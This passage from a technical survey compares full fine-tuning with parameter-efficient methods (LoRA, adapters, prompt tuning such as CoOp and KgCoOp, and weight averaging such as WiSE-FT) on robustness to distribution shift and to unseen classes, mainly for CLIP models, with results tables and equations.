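Full fine-tuning succeeded more often in all five adapted scenes (106 trials to 91 in total) but less often in all five second scenes (39 to 60). Both tests used the same trained models, so differences in training between the tests can't explain the reversal.

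Syed and colleagues tested every model after ten passes through the demonstrations, but in their simulated experiments, the error of full fine-tuning on held-out demonstrations began to rise at the fourth pass. They caution that full fine-tuning might have done better in the second scenes if they had stopped it earlier.

### New conditions and biased training data

A model can also fail on data that contain nothing new. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A model that relies on the background will fail when those proportions change, even though the training set included both animals in both settings. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish this dataset bias from a failure to extrapolate, such as when a model trained only on daytime photographs is tested on night-time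 ones. They argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights w. If the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

ŵ = w\* + P w₀

Here w₀ is the initial weights, P keeps only the part of w₀ at right angles to W, and w\* depends only on the training data, so pretraining can affect the result only through w₀. The data completely determine the model's answers inside W, including any bias, and training leaves the pretrained weights unchanged outside it. The theorem applies to training that has converged, so if training stops early, w₀ may still have some influence inside W.

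Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet, measuring the effective robustness of pretrained models relative to models trained from random initialization. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from training, but almost none when a coloured tint was a misleading clue to the class or when the class frequencies changed. Linear probing before full fine-tuning, which reduces feature distortion, did not help with the biased data.

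Changing the data did help on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In it, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 images of women, pairing each original with a copy edited to have the opposite hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on this set was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and pretraining helped it extend what it had learned to men.

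Those experiments used full fine-tuning, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that partly tuned models are often more robust. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) varied the number of trained parameters. They used TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as bank records. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group of people or cases it handles worst, and averaged it over five datasets.

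| What they trained | Share of parameters | Ordinary training | Training that emphasises the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input adapter | about 0.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
| Query scaling, which adjusts attention to the training examples | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |
| Decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Whole model | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |

With ordinary training, no choice of parameters to update did much better than the original model's 47.9%. Changing the training objective added more than 20 points in every row. TabPFN reads the labelled training table as part of its input, so even the original model was exposed to the bias. Freezing weights may protect an image classifier somewhat better, because its pretrained features don't come from the biased dataset.

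### Which layers to train

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on a large dataset and then adapted it to a new domain with a small labelled set from that domain. Surgical fine-tuning means training one group of neighbouring layers and freezing the rest. Training the early layers worked best when the images were blurred or noisy, the middle layers when the classes contained new subgroups, and the last layer when the relation between features and labels changed.

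The best group beat full fine-tuning on all seven of their main datasets, by between 0.4 and 7.9 points. To find it, they had to train each group in turn and compare the results on held-out labels from the new domain. Two further datasets show the cost of a wrong choice:

| Layers trained in a CLIP vision transformer | Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | FMoW (satellite images from new years and regions) |
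|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Input embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three layers | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Output layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |

The two-layer network vᵀφ(Bx), where φ replaces negative numbers with zero, illustrates why it matters which layer is trained. If a new camera changes every input x to Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Training v alone may fail because B may discard information in the altered inputs that the correct output depends on. If every correct output changes sign instead, replacing v with −v is enough. Training B alone fails if all the entries of v are positive, because the output can then never be negative.

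Lee and colleagues also prove that training only the first layer can beat full fine-tuning when there are few examples from the new domain. Full fine-tuning changes the output layer to fit those examples, which makes the model's predictions worse on inputs they don't cover. In their experiments with corrupted images, the advantage of training only the early layers shrank as the number of examples grew.

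Later work found similar patterns. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) generates new weights for each test domain, and these changed most in the early layers for altered images and in the middle layers for new subgroups. In the five robot models that Syed and colleagues studied, changes of appearance mainly affected the vision layers, while reworded instructions mainly affected the language layers. But when several changes occurred together, training only the most affected part did worse than spreading the same number of LoRA parameters over the whole model. For the largest model, the success rate was 56.1% when only that part was trained and 62.4% when the parameters were spread out.

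### Do small updates win when the shift is large?

The radar and robot results support this only when the model must work in a domain that its fine-tuning data did not cover. Even then it is not a general rule. In the airflow experiment, full fine-tuning had the lowest error despite a severe shift, and training the fewest parameters lost nearly all the benefit of pretraining. The frozen radar network is another counterexample, since it had the smallest update of all but did far worse than full fine-tuning on the new viewing angle. For biased data, the objective mattered much more than the size of the update.

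It is also hard to say what makes a shift large. The new age group and the new dataset were about equally difficult for the pretrained features, since the frozen radar network scored 64.7% on the first and 63.9% on the second. But fine-tuning all the weights on Glasgow raised the score on the new age group by 17 points and lowered the score on the new dataset by 33. Before choosing a method, a developer could check for such damage by comparing the fine-tuned features with the original ones on a few labelled examples from the new domain.

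## Vision-language models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on altered images

Some pretrained models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, can already do a task before being fine-tuned on it, so researchers can measure what they lose in fine-tuning as well as what they gain. Without training on ImageNet, CLIP classified photographs well and was also unusually good with sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet made it worse at classifying the unfamiliar images, and PEFT usually did less damage.

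### How CLIP classifies

CLIP consists of an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which turn a picture x and a caption s into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the web. Training compares each image with all the captions in a batch and makes it more similar to its own caption than to the others. If the vectors have length one, the loss for image xᵢ and its caption sᵢ is

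−log [ exp(g(xᵢ)·h(sᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(g(xᵢ)·h(sⱼ)/τ) ]

A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with all the images. The two terms together are called a contrastive loss, and the number τ controls how sharply it separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and passes the captions through the text encoder. CLIP predicts the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector g(x). If the caption vectors form the columns of a matrix W, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW, so W serves as an output layer built from the class names. Developers usually average the vectors for several wordings of each caption.

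### What training on ImageNet costs

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes zero-shot CLIP as the first method to achieve substantial effective robustness (accuracy above the baseline trend) consistently across several natural distribution shifts. The researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five other datasets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNetV2 closely imitates ImageNet, and ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs.

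| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

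Full fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet and the test set that closely imitates it, but reduced accuracy on the other four sets. Effective robustness fell by more than the 4.8-point drop in mean accuracy, because the baseline trend predicts higher accuracy on shifted data when ImageNet accuracy rises.

Linear probing also lowered accuracy on those four sets, though by less. The image features did not change, so the new output layer must have caused the whole drop. Freezing the pretrained network is therefore not enough to keep all of CLIP's robustness. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the damage from full fine-tuning to a poor starting output layer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from the class-name layer.

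### Averaging the weights

The last row of the table shows WiSE-FT, the remedy that Wortsman and colleagues proposed. It combines the zero-shot weights θ₀ with the fully fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The table uses α = 0.5, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the new domain. The accuracies of the two original models average 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. The model with averaged weights scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either original model on both measures.

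The reason is easiest to see with linear probing. The two models then differ only in their output layers, W₀ and W₁, and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

Averaging the weights thus gives the same scores as averaging the outputs. The two models make different mistakes, and when they disagree, the averaged prediction tends to match that of the more confident model. This was more often the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, but more often the zero-shot model on all the shifted sets except ImageNetV2.

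This equation fails when the two models differ in every layer. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally gives a useless network. Averaging probably works here because fine-tuning started at θ₀ and stayed in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues left open the question of why accuracy on shifted data also stays high along that line.

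At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT halves the change to each weight but doesn't reduce the number of weights that change, so a model can recover its robustness without training fewer parameters. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing distance from θ₀ during training, but this did not match the best results from averaging. Keeping the weights close to θ₀ therefore doesn't fully explain the recovery either.

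### LoRA with more parameters than full fine-tuning

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with several PEFT methods on the same five shifted sets, using CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model than the one above. RepAdapter is an adapter without a nonlinear function, and R-Adapter is the paper's own method.

| Method | Parameters trained | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean of the five |
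|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 63.4% | 55.9% | 69.3% | 42.3% | 44.5% | 31.4% | 48.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.4 million | 75.9% | 64.7% | 57.0% | 39.8% | 39.5% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| LoRA, full rank | 163.6 million | 78.0% | 66.2% | 60.0% | 42.3% | 45.0% | 27.4% | 48.2% |
| RepAdapter, rank 16 | 1.0 million | 74.3% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 30.4% | 49.7% |
| RepAdapter, full rank | 41.0 million | 76.9% | 65.5% | 60.1% | 41.3% | 44.2% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
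| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 88.4 million | 76.6% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 52.4% |
| R-Adapter, full rank | 20.5 million | 77.7% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 35.6% | 54.3% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning on every set, and its mean of 48.2% on the shifted sets was almost as high as the zero-shot model's. The two means are close because LoRA's gain of 10.3 points on ImageNetV2 offset losses on other sets, including 9.3 points on renditions. Without ImageNetV2, the means are 46.9% for the zero-shot model, 43.7% for LoRA and 39.1% for full fine-tuning. On the sets that differ most from ImageNet, LoRA therefore lost 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.8 for full fine-tuning.

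This full-rank version of LoRA trained nearly twice as many parameters as full fine-tuning, because the two factors of its update to a square matrix each have as many entries as the matrix itself. Its lead therefore can't come from training fewer parameters. It also can't come from a limit on rank, because the update can equal any matrix of the same size.

Differences in the training recipes could matter more. Kim and colleagues put the LoRA and adapter modules in both of CLIP's encoders, whereas full fine-tuning, judging by the parameter counts, changed only the image encoder and the output layer. They trained the adapters to match images with captions, using CLIP's original contrastive loss, but they don't state the loss for LoRA or for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning usually discards the text encoder and trains the model to raise the score of the correct class.

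Such a change can have a large effect even without PEFT. For a related model, CLIP ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues list a mean of 52.8% on the shifted sets after ordinary full fine-tuning and 60.2% after FLYP, which trains all the weights of both encoders with the contrastive loss. That 7.4-point gain is larger than LoRA's 4.0-point lead on ViT-B/32, so LoRA's lead may come partly or entirely from the recipe.

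LoRA's higher ImageNet accuracy also complicates the comparison. The increase from 75.9% to 78.0% on ImageNet is 0.12 on the logit scale, and an equal increase on the shifted sets would raise accuracy from 44.2% to about 47.1%. If the baseline trend had a slope of one, it would account for about 2.9 of LoRA's 4.0-point gain on those sets. RepAdapter at rank 16 is better evidence for PEFT, because it scored 1.6 points lower than full fine-tuning on ImageNet but 5.5 points higher on the shifted sets.

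Increasing RepAdapter's rank from 16 to full raised its ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered its mean accuracy on the shifted sets by 2.0 points. Because this comparison is within one method, it supports the idea that training fewer parameters protects robustness. However, the same increase in R-Adapter's rank raised its mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 52.5% to 54.3%. Evidently, training more parameters doesn't have to reduce robustness if something else keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour.

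### Eight PEFT methods in the image encoder

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed one difference between the recipes. They built the output layer from the class names, discarded the text encoder, and applied every method to the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16. They trained each model on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

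Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 42.5% on four shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. The eight PEFT methods, which included LoRA, BitFit and several adapters, reached 74.7% to 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 54.7% to 56.9% on the shifted sets. The least robust PEFT method led full fine-tuning by 12.2 points on the shifted sets, a gap too large for the small differences in ImageNet accuracy to explain.

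PEFT still lost some of CLIP's robustness. Kim and colleagues' zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 average 59.5% on these four sets, about 3 to 5 points above the PEFT models. The PEFT methods differed much less from one another than from full fine-tuning, although they change different parts of the network. BitFit, for example, was only half a point less robust than LoRA.

The size of the gap probably depends on the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet for ten passes at two learning rates, 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. They say standard fine-tuning has low robustness at the higher rate, which Mai and colleagues used for every method. A lower rate might therefore have improved full fine-tuning considerably. It might also have helped PEFT, but new modules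 usually need a higher rate than pretrained weights. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained R-Adapter at 0.0005.

The full fine-tuning baseline looks weak compared with the one from Kim and colleagues, which averages 53.7% on the same four sets. Their model was trained on all of ImageNet and reached 80.7% on it, so the larger training set may explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, the 13-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was measured in one particular setup.

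### Averaging after PEFT

WiSE-FT also works with PEFT. If LoRA adds an update ΔW to a frozen matrix W, averaging the matrices before and after training gives

(1 − α)W + α(W + ΔW) = W + αΔW

A developer can apply WiSE-FT by multiplying the PEFT update by α, without storing a second model. Mai and colleagues scaled their adapters this way and also averaged the output layers. WiSE-FT improved the PEFT models on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets, but it improved full fine-tuning so much more that the averaged, fully fine-tuned model then did better than the PEFT models on both.

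Averaging the fine-tuned weights with θ₀, which requires no further training, thus moved full fine-tuning from clearly worst to best. An equal mix of the two was enough to restore the zero-shot ability. For a developer willing to use averaging, a comparison can mislead about which method is better unless it averages the weights of both.

Kim and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with R-Adapter, which has averaging built in. An R-Adapter module outputs X + XW_adp, where X is its input and W_adp is the trained matrix. During training, the modules switch off at random 20% of the time, so the model learns to work without them. A running average of W_adp over the training steps replaces its final value, and the developer then scales the adapter by α = 0.5, as in WiSE-FT.

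Scaling contributed more than the other two steps. By itself, it raised the mean on the shifted sets from 47.7% to 53.5%, while the complete method reached 54.3%. The base version, without any of the three steps, was less robust than the zero-shot model. Kim and colleagues also modified the loss to allow several correct captions per image. When they kept a different feature of that loss but counted only one caption as correct, the mean fell to 47.0%. This is further evidence that a detail of the loss can matter as much as the choice between PEFT and full fine-tuning.

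On ViT-B/16, R-Adapter reached 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.8% on the shifted sets. Ordinary full fine-tuning with WiSE-FT reached 81.7% and 63.0%, and FLYP with WiSE-FT reached 82.9% and 63.1%. FLYP is the closer comparison because it also trains both encoders with a contrastive loss. R-Adapter was 1.7 points better than FLYP on the shifted sets and 0.9 points worse on ImageNet. On the largest CLIP model, Kim and colleagues report that R-Adapter averaged 78.9% on the shifted sets, two points above WiSE-FT. However, its five individual scores average 77.9%, so the lead is one point.

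Mai and colleagues used fewer images and the same learning rate for every method, while Kim and colleagues changed the loss, the trained encoder and the averaging procedure together. These differences could explain the opposite rankings. In both papers, averaging greatly narrowed the gap between PEFT and full fine-tuning on the shifted sets.

### Deliberately corrupted images and text

The shifted sets above contain collected or drawn images. Other tests use a program to corrupt ordinary test images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated snow. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 ways of adapting a model under 96 image corruptions and 87 text corruptions, the latter including misspellings, dropped words and changes of style.

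Their models did not train on ImageNet and had to write their answers. In the main one, CLIP-BART, CLIP's image encoder passes its features to a language model called BART. The tasks were answering questions about images (VQAv2 and GQA), reasoning about images (NLVR²) and writing captions (MSCOCO). Chen and colleagues summarise each method by its relative robustness:

RR = 1 − (P_I − P_O)/P_I = P_O/P_I

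P_I is the model's score on the original test data, P_O is its score on the corrupted data, and RR is the ratio of P_O to P_I. RR is unrelated to Taori and colleagues' relative robustness, which is a difference in accuracy between two models. The table shows P_O, calculated by multiplying RR by P_I, for full fine-tuning and for one set of adapters shared by all the tasks, at the highest level of corruption. Captions have their own score, which can exceed 100. The other scores are accuracies in per cent.

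| Corruption and test | Full fine-tuning: original | RR | Corrupted | Adapters: original | RR | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, VQAv2 | 66.8 | 84.9% | 56.6 | 65.4 | 85.8% | 56.0 |
| Images, GQA | 55.0 | 89.2% | 49.1 | 54.1 | 82.5% | 44.7 |
| Images, NLVR² | 73.0 | 90.3% | 66.0 | 73.9 | 90.0% | 66.5 |
| Images, captions | 115.0 | 68.4% | 78.7 | 115.0 | 68.7% | 79.0 |
| Text, VQAv2 | 66.8 | 73.7% | 49.2 | 65.4 | 77.6% | 50.7 |
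| Text, GQA | 55.0 | 66.9% | 36.8 | 54.1 | 67.5% | 36.5 |
| Text, NLVR² | 73.0 | 87.1% | 63.6 | 73.9 | 88.5% | 65.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning while performing comparably on the original data. The table partly supports this, since adapters have the higher RR in five of the seven rows. But they have the higher score on corrupted data in only four, and in three rows the method with the higher RR has the lower score. On VQAv2 with corrupted images, for example, the adapters kept a larger share of their original score, but that score was lower and they still gave fewer correct answers. The problem is clearer for LoRA with a separate module for each task. Its RR on GQA images was 91.2%, compared with 89.2% for full fine-tuning, but its accuracy on them was 47.4%, compared with 49.1%.

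A ratio can favour a weak model, which has a lower score to lose from. A model that ignores the image, for example, has an RR of 100% under every image corruption. The models often did rely on the text alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one, the models they tested on question answering and reasoning generally kept more than half of their original score. Chen and colleagues exclude the ratios of models with very low original scores, including prompt tuning on the question-answering and reasoning tasks, but smaller differences in original accuracy can still affect a ranking.

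The adapters' most convincing advantage is on VQAv2 with corrupted text, where they started lower and finished 1.6 points higher. On GQA with corrupted images, full fine-tuning was 4.4 points better. Sharing the adapters between tasks may explain part of that gap, since separate adapters for each task had a higher RR there (86.2%), though still below full fine-tuning's.

The ranking also depended on the language model. Chen and colleagues tested the models, without further training, on questions that doctors had asked about radiology images. Full fine-tuning did poorly compared with the other methods when the language model was BART, but came second out of six with T5.

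## Learned prompts and classes not seen in training

CLIP can sort images into any set of named classes, and a developer who adapts it to some classes may want to keep this ability for others. Prompt tuning leaves every weight in both of CLIP's encoders unchanged, but a learned prompt can still make CLIP less accurate than the zero-shot model on classes missing from the training data.

### Replacing the words around a class name

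CoOp, short for Context Optimization, takes a caption such as "a photo of a lemon", keeps the class name and replaces the other words with M trained vectors. The text encoder h then produces the vector for class i from

wᵢ = h(v₁, …, v_M, cᵢ)

Here v₁ to v_M are the trained vectors, shared by all classes, and cᵢ is the ordinary word vector (or vectors) for the class name. Training adjusts the shared vectors on a few labelled images so that each image becomes more similar to its own class than to the others.

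Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), who invented CoOp, examined its weaknesses in a second paper, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They used four trained vectors, initialized from the words "a photo of a". The vectors contain 2,048 numbers in total, compared with about 150 million parameters in CLIP.

### The base-to-new test

Zhou and colleagues used 11 datasets covering general objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite images and human actions. They split the classes of each dataset into two equal halves, base and new, trained on 16 images of each base class, and measured accuracy on each half separately. For an image from a new class, the model chose only among the new classes.

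They combined the two accuracies with the harmonic mean:

H = 2 × base × new / (base + new)

The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average when the two accuracies differ. A model with 90% accuracy on base classes and 50% on new ones has an ordinary average of 70% but a harmonic mean of 64.3%. The table gives results averaged over the 11 datasets. CoCoOp is a modified version of CoOp, explained below.

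| Model | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 75.83% |

CoOp scored 13 points higher than the zero-shot model on the base classes and 11 points lower on the new ones, so their harmonic means were almost equal. It scored lower on the new classes of every dataset, by between 0.3 points on ImageNet and 21.5 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. On Food101 it also scored lower on the base classes.

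The zero-shot model scored almost five points higher on the new classes than on the base classes, so the two halves aren't equally difficult. CoOp's loss of generality is therefore best measured by comparing its accuracy on the new classes with the zero-shot model's, rather than by the 19-point gap between its own base and new accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a test in which the model had to choose among all the classes at once, twice as many as it had seen in training. The zero-shot model scored 65.2%, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%, so CoOp's training improved on the zero-shot model by only 0.4 percentage points.

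### How a prompt alters classes it was not trained on

CoOp doesn't change the image encoder, so a photograph of a new class has exactly the same image vector as before. The whole loss comes from the vectors for the classes. Because every caption contains the same trained vectors, changing them moves the vector of every class, including those with no training images. For a small change Δv in the trained vectors,

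Δwᵢ ≈ JᵢΔv

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of wᵢ with respect to the trained vectors. The training loss compares images of base classes with the vectors of base classes, so training chooses a Δv whose effects on those vectors are useful. The same Δv also moves the vectors of the new classes, but the loss doesn't depend on where they go.

Moving all the class vectors by the same amount in the same direction would not change the ranking of the classes, apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length one. A prompt can therefore improve accuracy on the base classes only by moving their vectors differently from one another. It will usually move the new classes' vectors differently too, and some of those changes will be harmful. In an invented example, a picture of a wind farm has a similarity of 0.30 to "wind farm" and 0.28 to "railway". If the learned prompt lowers the first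 by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01, the model wrongly chooses "railway". Similarly, in the two-layer model used to explain feature distortion, LoRA changed the weight B₂ even though no training example involved it.

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, provide evidence for this account. Across the 11 datasets, CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes where its class vectors had moved further from those of the handwritten prompt. The largest move and the largest relative loss (20.6%) were both on DTD, the dataset of textures. Increasing the number of training images per base class from 4 to 16 raised CoOp's accuracy on base classes from 78.4% to 82.6%, but its accuracy on new classes stayed at 68.0%.

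### Adjusting the prompt to each image

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) adds a small network that reads the image vector x and produces a correction π(x). The method adds this correction to every trained vector:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + π(x)

Each image therefore gets its own prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes training focus on the individual image instead of on one set of classes. CoCoOp beat CoOp on the new classes of all 11 datasets but remained below the zero-shot model on seven of them. On aircraft models it scored 23.7%, compared with 36.3% for the zero-shot model.

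CoCoOp trains 34,816 parameters, 17 times as many as CoOp, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether size alone could explain its improvement over CoOp. When they increased CoOp to 60 trained vectors, or 30,720 parameters, its accuracy on the new classes of ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 65.3%. CoCoOp scored 70.4%.

CoCoOp is slow because the text encoder has to process every caption again for each image. Yao and colleagues measured a training time of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp, although part of the difference arises because CoCoOp processed images one at a time and CoOp processed them in batches of 32.

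Goswami, Karanam and colleagues (2023) went further in *CoPL* by adjusting the prompt to individual patches of the image. They report an average of 75.6% on new classes, which would beat the zero-shot model, but their scores for the 11 datasets average only 70.1%, lower than CoCoOp's.

### Keeping the prompt close to the handwritten one

Yao and colleagues' own method, KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization), uses the same trained vectors as CoOp but penalises the distance between the learned and handwritten class vectors:

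L = L_ce + λ × (1/N) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²

L_ce is CoOp's ordinary classification loss, N is the number of base classes, and wᵢ⁰ is the vector that the handwritten prompt gives for class i. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and Yao and colleagues chose λ = 8.

KgCoOp averaged 80.7% on base classes and 73.6% on new ones, for a harmonic mean of 77.0%. Compared with Yao and colleagues' own run of CoOp, the penalty lowered base accuracy by 1.9 points and raised new-class accuracy by 5.6. The penalty is summed over only the base classes but also helped on new ones, as one would expect if the damage spreads through the shared vectors. KgCoOp's average on new classes was still 0.6 points below the zero-shot model's, but it scored higher than that model on seven of the 11 datasets. Adding the same penalty to CoCoOp raised its new-class accuracy to 74.8%, slightly above the zero-shot model's,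 and lowered its base accuracy to 78.0%.

Accuracy on new classes can improve without a loss of accuracy on base classes. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) combines CoOp with a different penalty and two other changes to training. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 73.8% on new classes and from 82.4% to 82.8% on base classes.

### New styles are easier than new classes

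Learned prompts do better when the classes stay the same and the images change. Zhou et al. and Yao et al. both trained prompts on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then tested them on four shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 66.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
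| ImageNetV2 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 46.2% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Mean of the four shifted sets | 57.2% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 60.1% |

All three learned prompts beat the zero-shot model on every set. The mechanism above may explain this, because each of the 1,000 classes had training images, so the loss controlled the position of every class vector, and the frozen image encoder still produced its original features for sketches and paintings.

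The gains on the shifted sets are smaller than the improvement on ImageNet might suggest. CoOp raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 71.5%, an increase of 0.22 on the logit scale. An equal logit increase on the shifted sets would have brought their mean accuracy to nearly 63%, but it reached 59.3%. If the baseline trend has a slope of about one, CoOp's effective robustness fell even though its accuracy on the shifted sets rose.

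Learned prompts also helped when the setting of the images changed. Zhou and colleagues used seven datasets in which the test images show the same classes as the training images but in different surroundings. The zero-shot model averaged 67.2%, CoOp 73.3% and CoCoOp 72.7%. CoCoOp adjusts the prompt to each image, which had helped a lot with new classes but made no clear difference here.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same test

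The CoOp, CoCoOp and KgCoOp results compare learned prompts with one another and with the zero-shot model, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would lose more or less accuracy on new classes. Zhou and colleagues thought that training the whole model might damage its representations, and that expectation is still common. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026), for example, cites earlier work for the view that training all the parameters on a few images per class tends to cause overfitting. The term "fine-tuning" can also mislead. *Improving Zero-Shot Generalization for CLIP with Synthesized Prompts* (2023) warns that fine-tuning methods make CLIP much worse on new classes, but it builds on parameter-efficient methods, namely CoOp and two kinds of adapter.

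Liu, Li and Yu (2024), in *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners*, ran the test with full fine-tuning. Their method, CLIP-CITE, trains both encoders with three losses. The first trains the model to classify images, starting from the text encoder's class vectors. The second is a contrastive loss that matches images with class captions. The third penalises departures from the original CLIP's image–text similarities. After training, CLIP-CITE averages the fine-tuned and original weights equally, as in WiSE-FT.

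| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| KgCoOp | 80.7% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| CLIP-CITE, before averaging the weights | 85.8% | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| CLIP-CITE, after averaging the weights | 85.5% | 77.1% | 81.1% |

Without averaging, full fine-tuning matched KgCoOp on new classes and beat it by five points on base classes. Averaging then added 3.6 points on new classes and subtracted 0.3 on base classes. Training every weight therefore does not necessarily harm generalization more than training 2,048 numbers in a prompt.

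The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trained parameters, because CLIP-CITE has more safeguards than KgCoOp. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding their contrastive and similarity losses to prompt methods on ImageNet. With these losses, MaPLe, which trains prompts in both encoders, reached 76.7% on base classes and 70.9% on new ones, compared with 78.4% and 71.1% for CLIP-CITE. The prompt methods apparently didn't use weight averaging, which could account for more than the 0.2-point difference on new classes. The published figures for CoOp with these losses are unreliable, because its base and new accuracies imply a harmonic mean of 74.4%, but the paper gives 72.1%.

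A simpler form of full fine-tuning, with a linear output layer on top of the image encoder, reached only 60.9% on the base classes of EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, compared with 92.2% for CoOp and 95.6% for CLIP-CITE. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting because the model's training accuracy kept rising. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, they list a mean of 57.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, lower than for any of the learned prompts, and 60.7% for CLIP-CITE, higher than for all of them. These differences between fine-tuning recipes are larger than most of the differences between prompt methods.

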